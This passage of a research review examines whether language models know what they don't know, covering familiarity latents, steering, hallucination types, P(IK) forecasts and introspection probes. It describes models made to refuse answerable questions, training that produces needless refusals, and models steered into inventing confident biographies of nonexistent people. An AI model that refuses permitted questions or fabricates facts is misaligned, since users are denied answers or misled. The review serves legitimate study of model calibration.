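Not remembering lowered the ratings much more for memorable items. The average rating was also lower when the person who couldn't remember was an expert in the subject (−1.46) than when they were a novice (−0.10, close to neutral).

To reason this way about themselves, people have to know how expert they are. Gentner and Collins suspected that people judge this while searching their memory, by noticing how many similar things they can recall. In a second experiment, also with 14 students, the imaginary person remembered either two similar items or five. If the idea was right, being told that the person didn't remember the target should have lowered the average rating more with five items than with two. But it lowered the rating by only 0.63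 points with five items, compared with 1.32 with two.

This is weak evidence against the idea, because the longer list may have drawn the students' attention to how likely the event was. The students were also judging somebody else's memory, not their own. How people judge their own expertise remained open, and mistakes in that judgment matter. Somebody who thinks they would remember an event 95% of the time, but would actually remember it half the time, will confidently answer "no" when there is still a one in three chance that it happened.

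### Why the basis of the judgment matters

These experiments suggest three ways an agent could judge that it doesn't know something, each of which would fail under different conditions. A direct signal from memory, like the one Hart proposed, would fail if it were weak or faulty, but a wrong answer coming to mind would not necessarily affect it. Cues such as familiarity and partial recall fail when they lead to the wrong judgment, as with Koriat's misleading translations. Reasoning about what it would remember fails when the agent is mistaken about its own memory, even if it searched that memory well.

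The remedies therefore differ. If people rely on what comes to mind, then improving their memory should also improve their judgment of it. Consistent with this, the 16 students with the best recognition scores in Koriat's first experiment were also better at telling which strings they would recognise. The correlation between their ratings and their success averaged 0.67, compared with 0.40 for the other students. Koriat (1995) later adds that "when memory is inaccurate, metamemory will also be inaccurate." An agent that judges its memory this way gets its worst warnings on the subjects where it most needs them. Someone who reasons about their memory instead needs an accurate idea of which subjects they have covered and how well.

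An accurate judgment doesn't reveal which of these methods produced it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) apply this point to language models. They argue that a test of introspection must require privileged access, meaning that nobody could pass it using only cues in the input. They re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activations. Simple classifiers that saw only a basic encoding of the input words did at least as well as the models, so the models' success didn't prove that they had inspected their own states. Likewise, a model that declines a question about an obscure botanist could be reacting to the unfamiliar name, without being able to detect whether it has stored her birthday.

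## How models recognise familiar names, and how familiarity misleads them

Three studies from 2025 examined the internal activations of small open models and one of Anthropic's commercial models to find out what a model is responding to when it declines a question about, say, an obscure botanist. They found signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and showed that changing these signals can make a model decline a question or invent an answer. The signals are much less useful for telling whether the model has the particular fact that a question asks for.

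### Finding a signal for unfamiliar names

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. A single number in the list rarely stands for anything recognisable. Researchers have more success with directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network that learns a large dictionary of such directions. It approximates a token's list of numbers, x, as

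x̂ = b + Σ aⱼdⱼ

where each dⱼ is a direction, aⱼ is how strongly it is present, and b is a constant. Training the autoencoder reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of directions with aⱼ above zero)

The first term penalises a poor approximation, and the second penalises using many directions at once. Because only a few directions are active on any token, people can often work out what a direction stands for by reading the texts that activate it. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a latent.

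In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) searched for latents that respond to whether a model knows about something. They used ready-made autoencoders for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. From Wikidata they took basketball players, films, cities and songs, and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They accept that the labels are rough, since a model can guess an attribute correctly, or know about a film but miss the attributes tested.

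They then compared how often each latent was active on the last token of known and unknown names:

score for "unknown" = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A latent that was active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. To find a general signal, the researchers scored each latent separately on players, films, cities and songs, and chose the one whose lowest score across the four was highest. They reversed the subtraction to find a latent for known names. The best candidates were in the middle layers. The "known" latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" latent on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended also activated the "unknown" latents more often.

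A model processes text from left to right, so at the end of the name "12 Angry Men" in the sentence above, it hasn't yet reached "was directed by", and the latents can't reflect whether it knows the director. At most they reflect how much it knows about the film in general. The labels have the same limit, because a film can count as known even if the model gets its director wrong.

### Turning refusals on and off

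To test whether the latents affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations while the model runs:

x_new = x + αd

They did this with the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, on 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the model declined some of them. When they added the "unknown" direction, it declined nearly all of them, for all four kinds of entity. It also declined to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Adding the "known" direction made refusals slightly less common. Asked when a made-up player called Wilson Brown was born, the unmodified model said it had no access to such details. With the "known" direction added, it described him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

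The researchers had found these latents in the base model, using autoencoders trained on it. Google later taught the chat model to decline, partly with examples that encourage refusals. Since these latents also control refusals in the chat model, Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training attached refusals to a familiarity signal that already existed. This would help explain why, in Kang's trivia experiment, a model trained to say "I don't know" to some unfamiliar questions also said it to others.

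Steering also affected how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2, the early layers gather information about an entity at the last token of its name, and attention in later layers carries the relevant attribute to where the answer begins. The model attends more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced that attention, even for known names. So when the steered model declined to give LeBron James's birthplace, it may have been partly unable to retrieve it.

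The same signal had little influence on what the model said about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked yes-or-no questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering changed this only slightly.

### How much the model depends on this signal

In the steering experiments, the added direction was about twice as large as the activations themselves. A push of that size might change the model's behaviour in ways that its ordinary activations never do. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this by giving the latents only values that occur naturally. They paired a question about a known entity with a matching question about an unknown one, copied the latent's value from the second into the first, and measured

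(abstention after copying − abstention before copying) / (abstention on unknown entities − abstention on known entities)

Suppose a model declines 70% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of those about known ones. If copying the latent's value raises the 10% to 16%, the latent accounts for 6 of the 60 percentage points between them, and the result is 0.1. A result of 1 would mean the latent could produce the whole difference by itself.

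Che and Li reproduced the strong effect of steering in Gemma 2 2B. But copying either latent's natural values transferred only a small fraction of the difference in abstention. A separate direction, for refusing instructions, did have an effect at natural values, so the test could detect such effects.

They also calculated directions more simply, by subtracting the average activations for unknown entities from those for known ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying a value along this direction greatly increased abstention, but removing it did little to prevent abstention. In Gemma 2 2B, removal had the larger effect. Removal may have done little in Llama because several parts of the model carry the same information, so the others make up for the loss of one.

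The "unknown" latent is therefore a good indicator that a name is unfamiliar, and experimenters can use it to strongly control refusals, but the model seems to rely on it only a little. Ferrando and colleagues had found that refusals dropped sharply when they removed the latent's direction from all the weights that could produce it. That change affects every layer at once, though, so it doesn't show how much the latent contributes at the point where they found it.

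### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that its Claude models decline to answer by default, and answer only when something switches that default off. The evidence comes from a longer paper about Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread site. The researchers broke the model's activations into features, which play the same role as latents, and graphed which features contributed to a particular word in the reply.

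Researchers tested a model with an invented name, Michael Batkin. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no chat formatting, the model continued with "Pickleball". The text had to continue with a sport, and the model had no other information to narrow the choice. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied with an apology and a statement that it couldn't find a definitive record of him. When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

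1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. Michael Jordan's name also activates features specific to him, and these activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. Michael Batkin's name does not.
4. The "known" features suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, so the model answers the question about Jordan. Nothing suppresses them for Batkin, and the model apologises.

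The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named a sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Contrary to expectation, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features by much more than the features vary naturally, which raises the same doubt as the steering in Gemma 2. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They chose to report examples where their method had worked, so the results don't show how often Claude relies on this process.

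In this account, a model's default of declining to answer holds only when nothing in the question looks familiar. Most questions people ask mention something the model has read about, which would explain why chatbots often guess despite this default.

### A familiar name and the wrong paper

The researchers then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model said it couldn't confidently name one.

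For Batson, as for Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. For Karpathy, several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. So the mistake arose at least partly because the model recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off the default refusal even though the model could not reliably name one of his papers. It then made a sensible guess, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper it named is among the best known in that field.

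This casts doubt on whether the model checks its own knowledge. The Transformer Circuits Thread paper says it is unclear whether the mechanism goes beyond "a plausible guess of what it is likely to know about", based on the names in the question. Such a guess would usually be right, because models know more about famous people than about obscure ones. People's feeling of knowing also depends partly on how familiar a question seems, and can mislead them in the same way. The paper conjectures that more advanced models may track what they know in more sophisticated ways.

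Ferrando and colleagues had looked for a signal closer to the one missing in the Karpathy case. They took questions that an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, had answered, and searched for latents whose activity differed between right and wrong answers. They measured this activity after the model had read the whole question, so a latent could in principle reflect whether the model knew the particular fact. The latent that best separated the two was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as "for reasons unknown".

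They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. This latent scored 0.73, so the model had some information about its coming mistakes but answered anyway.

### Wrong answers with an association behind them

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that some wrong answers come from the same process as right ones. In their example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but the model is drawing on a real association, because his name and Chicago often appear together in text. They call this an associated hallucination. If a model has learned nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston and says that she was born in Portland, they call that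 an unassociated hallucination.

The association is easy to fall for. Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught in Chicago, but the paper contrasts the false statement about his birthplace with the claim that he studied in Chicago, which it treats as true.

The experiments themselves used simpler facts. Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. To sort the wrong answers, they ran each sentence again but blocked attention from the person's name, so that later parts of the sentence could not draw on it. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens before and after, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

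JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is zero if blocking the name makes no difference, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. Blocking Brenda Johnston's name changes little if the model would answer Portland for almost anybody, but blocking Obama's name changes a lot if the model answers Chicago because the sentence is about him. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

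Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated. That share depends on a strict threshold, since the researchers counted an error as associated only if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. The unassociated group probably includes some errors based on weaker associations.

Because Cheang and colleagues used attention to define the groups, attention to the name would be expected to differ between them. They acknowledge this and compare other measurements. In the middle layers, the activations for names were about 5% smaller for unassociated errors than for correct answers, but about the same size for associated errors. They also compared activations at the last token before the answer, using a similarity measure where 1 means that two activations point in the same direction. By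 layer 25, the average similarity between sentences in the same group was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, but about 0.5 for unassociated errors. When the model draws little from the name, its activations depend more on the wording that the sentences share.

The kinds of error also vary with how popular the person is. The researchers divided people into three groups by how often their Wikipedia pages are viewed. The results for the least and most popular groups follow.

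| Popularity of the person | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The model made about half as many errors on the most popular people, but the share of its errors that were associated rose from about 1% to 29%. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, they will see more associated errors than the overall figure of 16% suggests. If a perfect detector removed every unassociated error about the most popular people, 66 of every 100 answers would remain, and 14 of those, or about one in five, would still be wrong.

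### What detectors can pick up

Cheang and colleagues tested five ways of detecting errors, each on a balanced mix of correct and wrong answers. Three used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict from the model's internal measurements whether an answer is right. The fourth used only the answer's probability, and the fifth used only the person's Wikipedia page views. The table gives the AUROC of each for Llama 3 8B.

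| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five detected unassociated errors well, scoring 0.86 to 0.93, but scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. Asking the model several times and checking whether its answers agreed also worked poorly on associated errors, as one would expect if a strong association produces the same wrong answer each time.

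Page views describe the person, not the model, yet they predicted unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. A high score for detecting these errors is therefore weak evidence that a model knows its own limits, unless it beats what a predictor with no access to the model could achieve.

The best probe scored above chance on associated errors, so the activations contain some information about whether a recalled answer is true. The table supports the qualified claim in the paper's subtitle that internal states "mainly" reflect recall rather than truthfulness.

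### What an "I don't know" label can attach to

The researchers next tried to train Llama 3 8B to decline questions. They paired 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors with refusals, and kept the original answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, the trained model declined 82% of those on which it had originally made unassociated errors. It declined only 28% of those with associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had originally answered correctly.

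They then trained another copy on 1,000 associated errors instead of the unassociated ones. This copy declined 23.5% of new questions with unassociated errors and 33% of those with associated errors. The 33% was only 5 percentage points higher than the rate for the first copy, whose training included no refusals of questions with associated errors.

These results suggest a limit on the relabelling procedures that developers use to teach models to admit gaps. Let h be the activations that the model has to go on when it starts its reply, and let r(h) be the chance that it declines given those activations. Then

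P(decline | associated error) − P(decline | correct answer) = Σ r(h) × [P(h | associated error) − P(h | correct answer)]

where the sum runs over all possible activations. If associated errors and correct answers produce the same activations equally often, the bracket is zero for every h. The model must then decline both kinds of question at the same rate, whatever the labels were. Training can teach a model to say "I don't know" on new questions only by attaching the phrase to some difference that the model represents.

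In practice the activations overlap only partly, and AUROC gives a rough idea of how many wrong answers a model could avoid as a result. Suppose a model declines whenever an internal score passes some threshold, and the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If the model may decline no more than 10% of the questions it would get right, it can decline about 79% of those it would get wrong with an AUROC of 0.93, but only about 28% with an AUROC of 0.69.

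Fine-tuning also changes a model's activations, so it might create a difference that was missing before. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment it mostly did not, although they trained for only one pass through 2,000 examples. With longer training, the model might have memorised which of those questions to decline, but that would not help it with new ones.

Cheng, Yang and their colleagues relabel questions without regard to why the model gets them wrong, so their "unknown" questions probably include both kinds of error. A refusal label on the question about the botanist's birthday can teach the model to decline when a name means little to it. The same label on a question about Obama's birthplace teaches it little that would apply to another famous person, and might make it more cautious about famous people in general. This could explain some of the needless refusals that such training produces,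 but to test it, someone would have to sort the training questions by kind of error and compare the results.

Associated errors may need a different remedy, such as having the model look up the fact or check its answer against a document. Cheang and colleagues recommend this sort of outside check. A document stating that Obama was born in Honolulu would give the model a way to tell the wrong answer from the right one.

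### Newer and larger models

These three studies used models that are small or several generations old, so the results may not hold for current models. Follow-up work has tested some of these results on newer models, and the familiarity signal has held up well.

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested 12 models from four families on real and invented Polish names. In the largest model of each family, a probe applied to the activations before the model began its answer separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. A classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79, so spelling accounted for much of the separation but not all of it.

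Steering had a strong effect on Gemma-4-12B, a much newer relative of the model that Ferrando's group used. Pushing its activations towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusal rate for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards "familiar" lowered its refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist.

The largest steering vector was about two-fifths the size of the activations, well below the strength used on Gemma 2, although Brzezinka applied it at every token. The experiment had only 42 athletes in each group and tested steering on the same athletes used to find the direction. It also does not show whether the model uses this direction without steering.

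Of the four largest models, only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. Without steering, it declined more than half of the questions about people but only 3% of those about cities, so its refusals depended on the topic as well as on familiarity. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models had the familiarity signal too but never declined in 1,600 answers each, apparently because nothing in their training had connected that signal to refusing.

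In a companion study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model, on famous, obscure and invented names. At every size, simple measures of the model's activations separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.95. But under a strict marking scheme, the smallest model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the larger ones about 2, 10 and 19. Some answers failed because they were cut short, and a more lenient scheme raised the counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33. Even so, the smallest model clearly recognised many names without being able to answer reliably about the people. The four models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, of which two were refusals and one was hedged.

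Other results suggest that models have more information about their errors than familiarity alone provides. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a Llama model that declined 62.9% of the questions in one test with a Qwen model that declined 1.7%. A probe on the Llama model predicted whether it would answer correctly about 25 percentage points better than predictions from the question text alone. The probe's task grouped refusals with wrong answers, but the advantage was still about 21 points when refusals were excluded, which suggests that the probe was detecting more than whether the model was about to decline.

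Much larger models also give useful signals. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to find invented names and other details in long answers. The probes scored 0.87, or 0.90 when the researchers also adjusted the model slightly. A method that measures how much the model's answers vary scored 0.71.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, provides the most relevant hint about associated errors. Models have often read these misconceptions, so repeating one is probably closer to the Obama mistake than to a blind guess. *PARALLAX* (2026) tested many detection methods on TruthfulQA, and several that use a model's internal states did little better than chance. One of the better probes scored 0.59 on Gemma 3 4B and 0.81 on Qwen2.5 72B, so larger models may represent more of the difference between a familiar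 falsehood and a fact. But these two models differ in more than size, and size made no difference on a second benchmark. Repeating the attention-blocking test on a large model would be a more direct check.

Frontier models show a pattern that fits the misfire in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming, and found that they declined to answer more often when the subject was invented than when it was real but obscure. An obscure subject may be just familiar enough to stop a model from declining, even when the model knows too little to answer. Behaviour alone can't confirm that explanation, because invented subjects may also sound odd enough for models to detect.

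## Whether a model can predict its own errors better than an outsider can

Developers can also train a model to forecast its own success directly. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. Before attempting a question, the model had to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer.

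To make the training data, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they entered the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They gave the model an extra output, a single number p, and trained it to minimise

−20 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is 20/30. The output therefore learns to predict the share of attempts that would succeed, which Yang and colleagues call expected accuracy and measure by sampling. A high share doesn't always mean knowledge. The researcher Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could pick numbers at random and be right about three times in four.

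The forecasts were well calibrated on new trivia questions, so where P(IK) was about 70%, about 70% of answers were right. The forecasts carried over to some other tasks better than to others. The table gives the largest model's AUROC for separating the questions it could usually answer from the rest.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
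| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Supplying a missing word in a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The forecasts also lost much of their calibration on new tasks. After training on trivia alone, the model gave low scores to nearly all the missing-word questions, although it could answer many of them. If it had declined every question with a P(IK) below 50%, it would have declined many that it could answer.

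P(IK) responded to information in the conversation, even though the model wasn't trained for this. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", it was 18%. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it rose to 78%. Relevant articles also raised the average across trivia questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones. That test didn't include irrelevant articles, so even an irrelevant one might have raised P(IK). In a test with mathematics problems, good hints raised P(IK), hints leading to a wrong answer raised it less, and hints written for a different problem, which served as a control, lowered it. P(IK) can therefore reflect both the information in a model's weights and the information in the conversation.

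### Why models need teaching

Kadavath and colleagues also asked models whether answers they had already written were true, and found that the larger models judged this fairly well when the prompt included examples. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) gave open models exam questions without the usual answer choices and asked the models how confident they were in their answers. The stated confidence was poorly calibrated, and no better in more capable models. They point out that there is little reason to expect a model trained to imitate human writing to be well calibrated, since most people are badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

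Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the methods that used no training, and the benefit of adding more shrank after about 5,000. The worst of the trained models separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than the best untrained model did. The trained models also gave lower confidence on questions with no known answer.

The predictor's training method also mattered. On multiple-choice questions, a probe trained on the model's existing activations did better than the untrained methods. On open-ended questions, good results required small changes to the model's weights. So training does more than extract a ready-made estimate from the model.

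### Judging the question or judging oneself

Kadavath and colleagues note in a footnote that a model trained to predict P(IK) may have learned how hard questions are for anybody rather than which ones it can answer itself. Hardly anyone knows the birthday of a minor botanist, so a low P(IK) for that question would usually be right even if it didn't depend on what this particular model had stored.

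Kapoor and colleagues use an imaginary friend, Alice, to explain the difference between recognising hard questions and judging an answer. Alice speaks many languages, some better than others. Someone who knew her error rate in each language could estimate how likely she was to make a mistake just by recognising the language, without understanding what she said. To find out how much of their predictors' skill came from this kind of information, the researchers trained another set on the original labels of right and wrong, but replaced the model's answers with wrong ones. These predictors could learn only which questions the model tended to get right. They did about as well as a probe on the unaltered model, but clearly worse than predictors trained on the real answers. Much of the skill of the predictors trained on real answers therefore came from recognising hard questions, and some came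 from judging the answer itself.

Judging an answer doesn't require self-knowledge, because another model can do it. Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 did. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with larger models. When Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B could see the answers they were judging, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

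Xiao and colleagues then hid the answers, so each model had to predict success from the question alone. Llama correctly predicted whether it would succeed 77.6% of the time, and Qwen correctly predicted whether Llama would succeed 78.2% of the time. They conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. But these two figures only weakly support that conclusion, because Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked about as well. Xiao and colleagues report similar results for other models and for models without this training.

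Kadavath and colleagues tried a sharper test, using two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different pretraining data. They trained each model to predict its own success, then looked only at trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

| | Only model A was right (650 questions) | Only model B was right (826 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46% | 41% |
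| B's average P(IK) | 41% | 48% |

Each model was more confident on the questions that it alone could answer, so the two forecasts reflected more than general difficulty. But the difference was only about six percentage points, and even on those questions the average forecast was below 50%.

In a second experiment, each model learned to predict both its own record of right and wrong answers and the other's. Model B predicted its own record better than Model A predicted B's, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. The two models tied at 0.863 on A's record, so only B showed a sign of self-knowledge.

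### A test for privileged knowledge

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test based on the same idea. The paper uses "privileged knowledge" to mean information inside a model that indicates whether its answer will be right and that an outsider could not recover from the question.

Their main models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Three datasets contained factual questions (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA) and two contained mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). They used the following procedure for each model, which they call the target.

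1. Have the target answer every question, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Give the same questions to the target and to the other models, and record each model's activations at the last token of the question, before it writes any answer.
3. Train one probe on the target's activations to predict the target's marks.
4. Train other probes on the other models' activations to predict the same marks.
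5. Subtract the AUROC of the best outside probe from that of the target's own probe.

This is a demanding comparison. The probe on a small Llama model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* beat predictions made from the question text, but another language model is a stronger baseline because it has also learned which people and subjects are obscure. The outside probes here were also trained on the target's record of successes and failures, so they lacked only access to its activations.

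On the full test sets, the models were not generally better than outsiders at predicting their own errors. Gemma was slightly better on factual questions, with an AUROC about 0.02 higher than the best outsider's. But Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside predictor of the other two models' errors, so its lead could come from representing questions better in general. In mathematics, even an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search and doesn't write answers, predicted a model's errors as well as the model itself did.

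### Why the disagreements matter

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the full test sets obscured any advantage a model has in predicting its own errors. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. An outside probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the other model it reads knew the answer.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 30. Only the first is right on 10 of the remaining 20, and only the second is right on the other 10. A probe that perfectly detected only whether the second model knew the answer would correctly predict whether the first model was right on 80 questions, but it would be wrong on all 20 where the models disagree. A probe that measured only how hard a question is for models in general would do no better than chance on those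 20, because one model succeeded and one failed on each. To beat chance on them, a probe needs information specific to the first model.

The researchers therefore compared the probes only on the disagreements. They did not retrain the probes on those questions, because a probe could then have learned to reverse the other model's signal and predicted the target perfectly without any information about it.

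On factual questions, each target's own probe now beat the outside probes, for all three models and all three datasets. The advantage was about 5%, by a measure that counts how much of the distance to a perfect score the target's own probe makes up:

(own AUROC − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC)

Models had no advantage over outsiders in predicting their own errors in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which any capable model can detect, while a model's ability to supply a fact depends more on what it happened to store. The pattern across layers fits this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage was absent in the early layers, appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the model, roughly where it would be retrieving stored facts about the subject, and then grew.

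The effect is small, though, and the percentage can make it look larger. In a follow-up that added a bigger model, Qwen3-32B, Gemma's advantage on the TriviaQA disagreements was 0.034 AUROC, or 6.8% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. These figures imply that, averaged over layers, the best outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. At the best layers, the scores work out to about 0.48 and 0.56. Even the better probe was therefore only slightly better than chance. Errors on these questions are hard to predict, partly because models tend to disagree on questions they are unsure about.

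The comparison also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. On the disagreements, any information in another model's activations about its own success is misleading about the target model's success. Part of the gap may therefore come from outside probes being misled rather than from target probes being well informed. The result is still evidence that models hold some private information about their own recall, since without it there would be no signal to mislead the outside probes. But it doesn't mean that a model would predict its own errors 5% better in ordinary use, because the advantage mostly disappears when agreements are included.

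Much of what the probes detected was familiarity with the subject. In another experiment, the researchers replaced each question with "This text discusses" followed by a list of the question's names and nouns. The probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. They kept 76% on MATH, where words such as "eigenvalue" reveal the topic, and none on GSM1K, where a word problem about a savings account can be easy or hard.

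### Other tests of self-knowledge

Experiments on other kinds of self-knowledge also disagree, partly because they use different outsiders. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether models can predict how an edit to the prompt would change their behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code containing the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b, it made the mistake in one of 30.

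Training on thousands of such cases made models much better at predicting their own behaviour. To test whether the models were using information that only they had, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on cases about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the researchers found no evidence of privileged access.

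In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested models' explanations and reached the opposite conclusion. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its verdict. A second model then predicted the first one's verdict on a similar patient, with and without the explanation. For the strongest models in five families, the explanations removed 30% to 36% of the second model's errors. When the researchers substituted an explanation by a different model that had given the same verdict, the reduction was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points smaller.

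The explanations swapped in from outsiders still gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. These outsiders were also weaker than those in the other experiments, because they had explained their own verdicts and had not been trained on the first model's record. An outsider trained on that record might have closed the gap. Some of the models could also draw on their own written reasoning, which the outsiders didn't see. The Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing before they answer, still had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

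Similarity can also produce an apparent advantage in self-prediction. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), Song and colleagues found that models predict each other better the more alike they are. A model is most similar to itself, so it may predict itself well without introspection.

### Introspection and metaknowledge

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, distinguishes metaknowledge from introspection, which are often conflated in this dispute. Metaknowledge is knowing what one knows, and a model can have it by learning general facts about itself. Introspection is access to one's current internal states. In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that recognised a name seemed to work separately from those that retrieved facts about the person. Lindsey takes this as an example of a model that can answer questions about its knowledge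 without introspecting. P(IK) could also be accurate without introspection.

For a report to count as introspective, Lindsey requires four things. Applied to a model that says it doesn't know the botanist's birthday, they would be:

- Accuracy: the model really doesn't have the date.
- Grounding: if it had the date, it would have said something else.
- Internality: it didn't work this out by reading its own earlier replies.
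- Metacognitive representation: it registers the lack itself, and isn't just putting a weak pull towards several dates into words.

A model can be useful without meeting all of these requirements. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried fails the third, because anyone could compare a model's two answers, but it still prevented many mistakes.

Lindsey tested for introspection by recording the activations that go with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adding them to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated conversation. The model was then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, before it had appeared in their replies. Lindsey concludes that these models have some introspective awareness but that it is highly unreliable.

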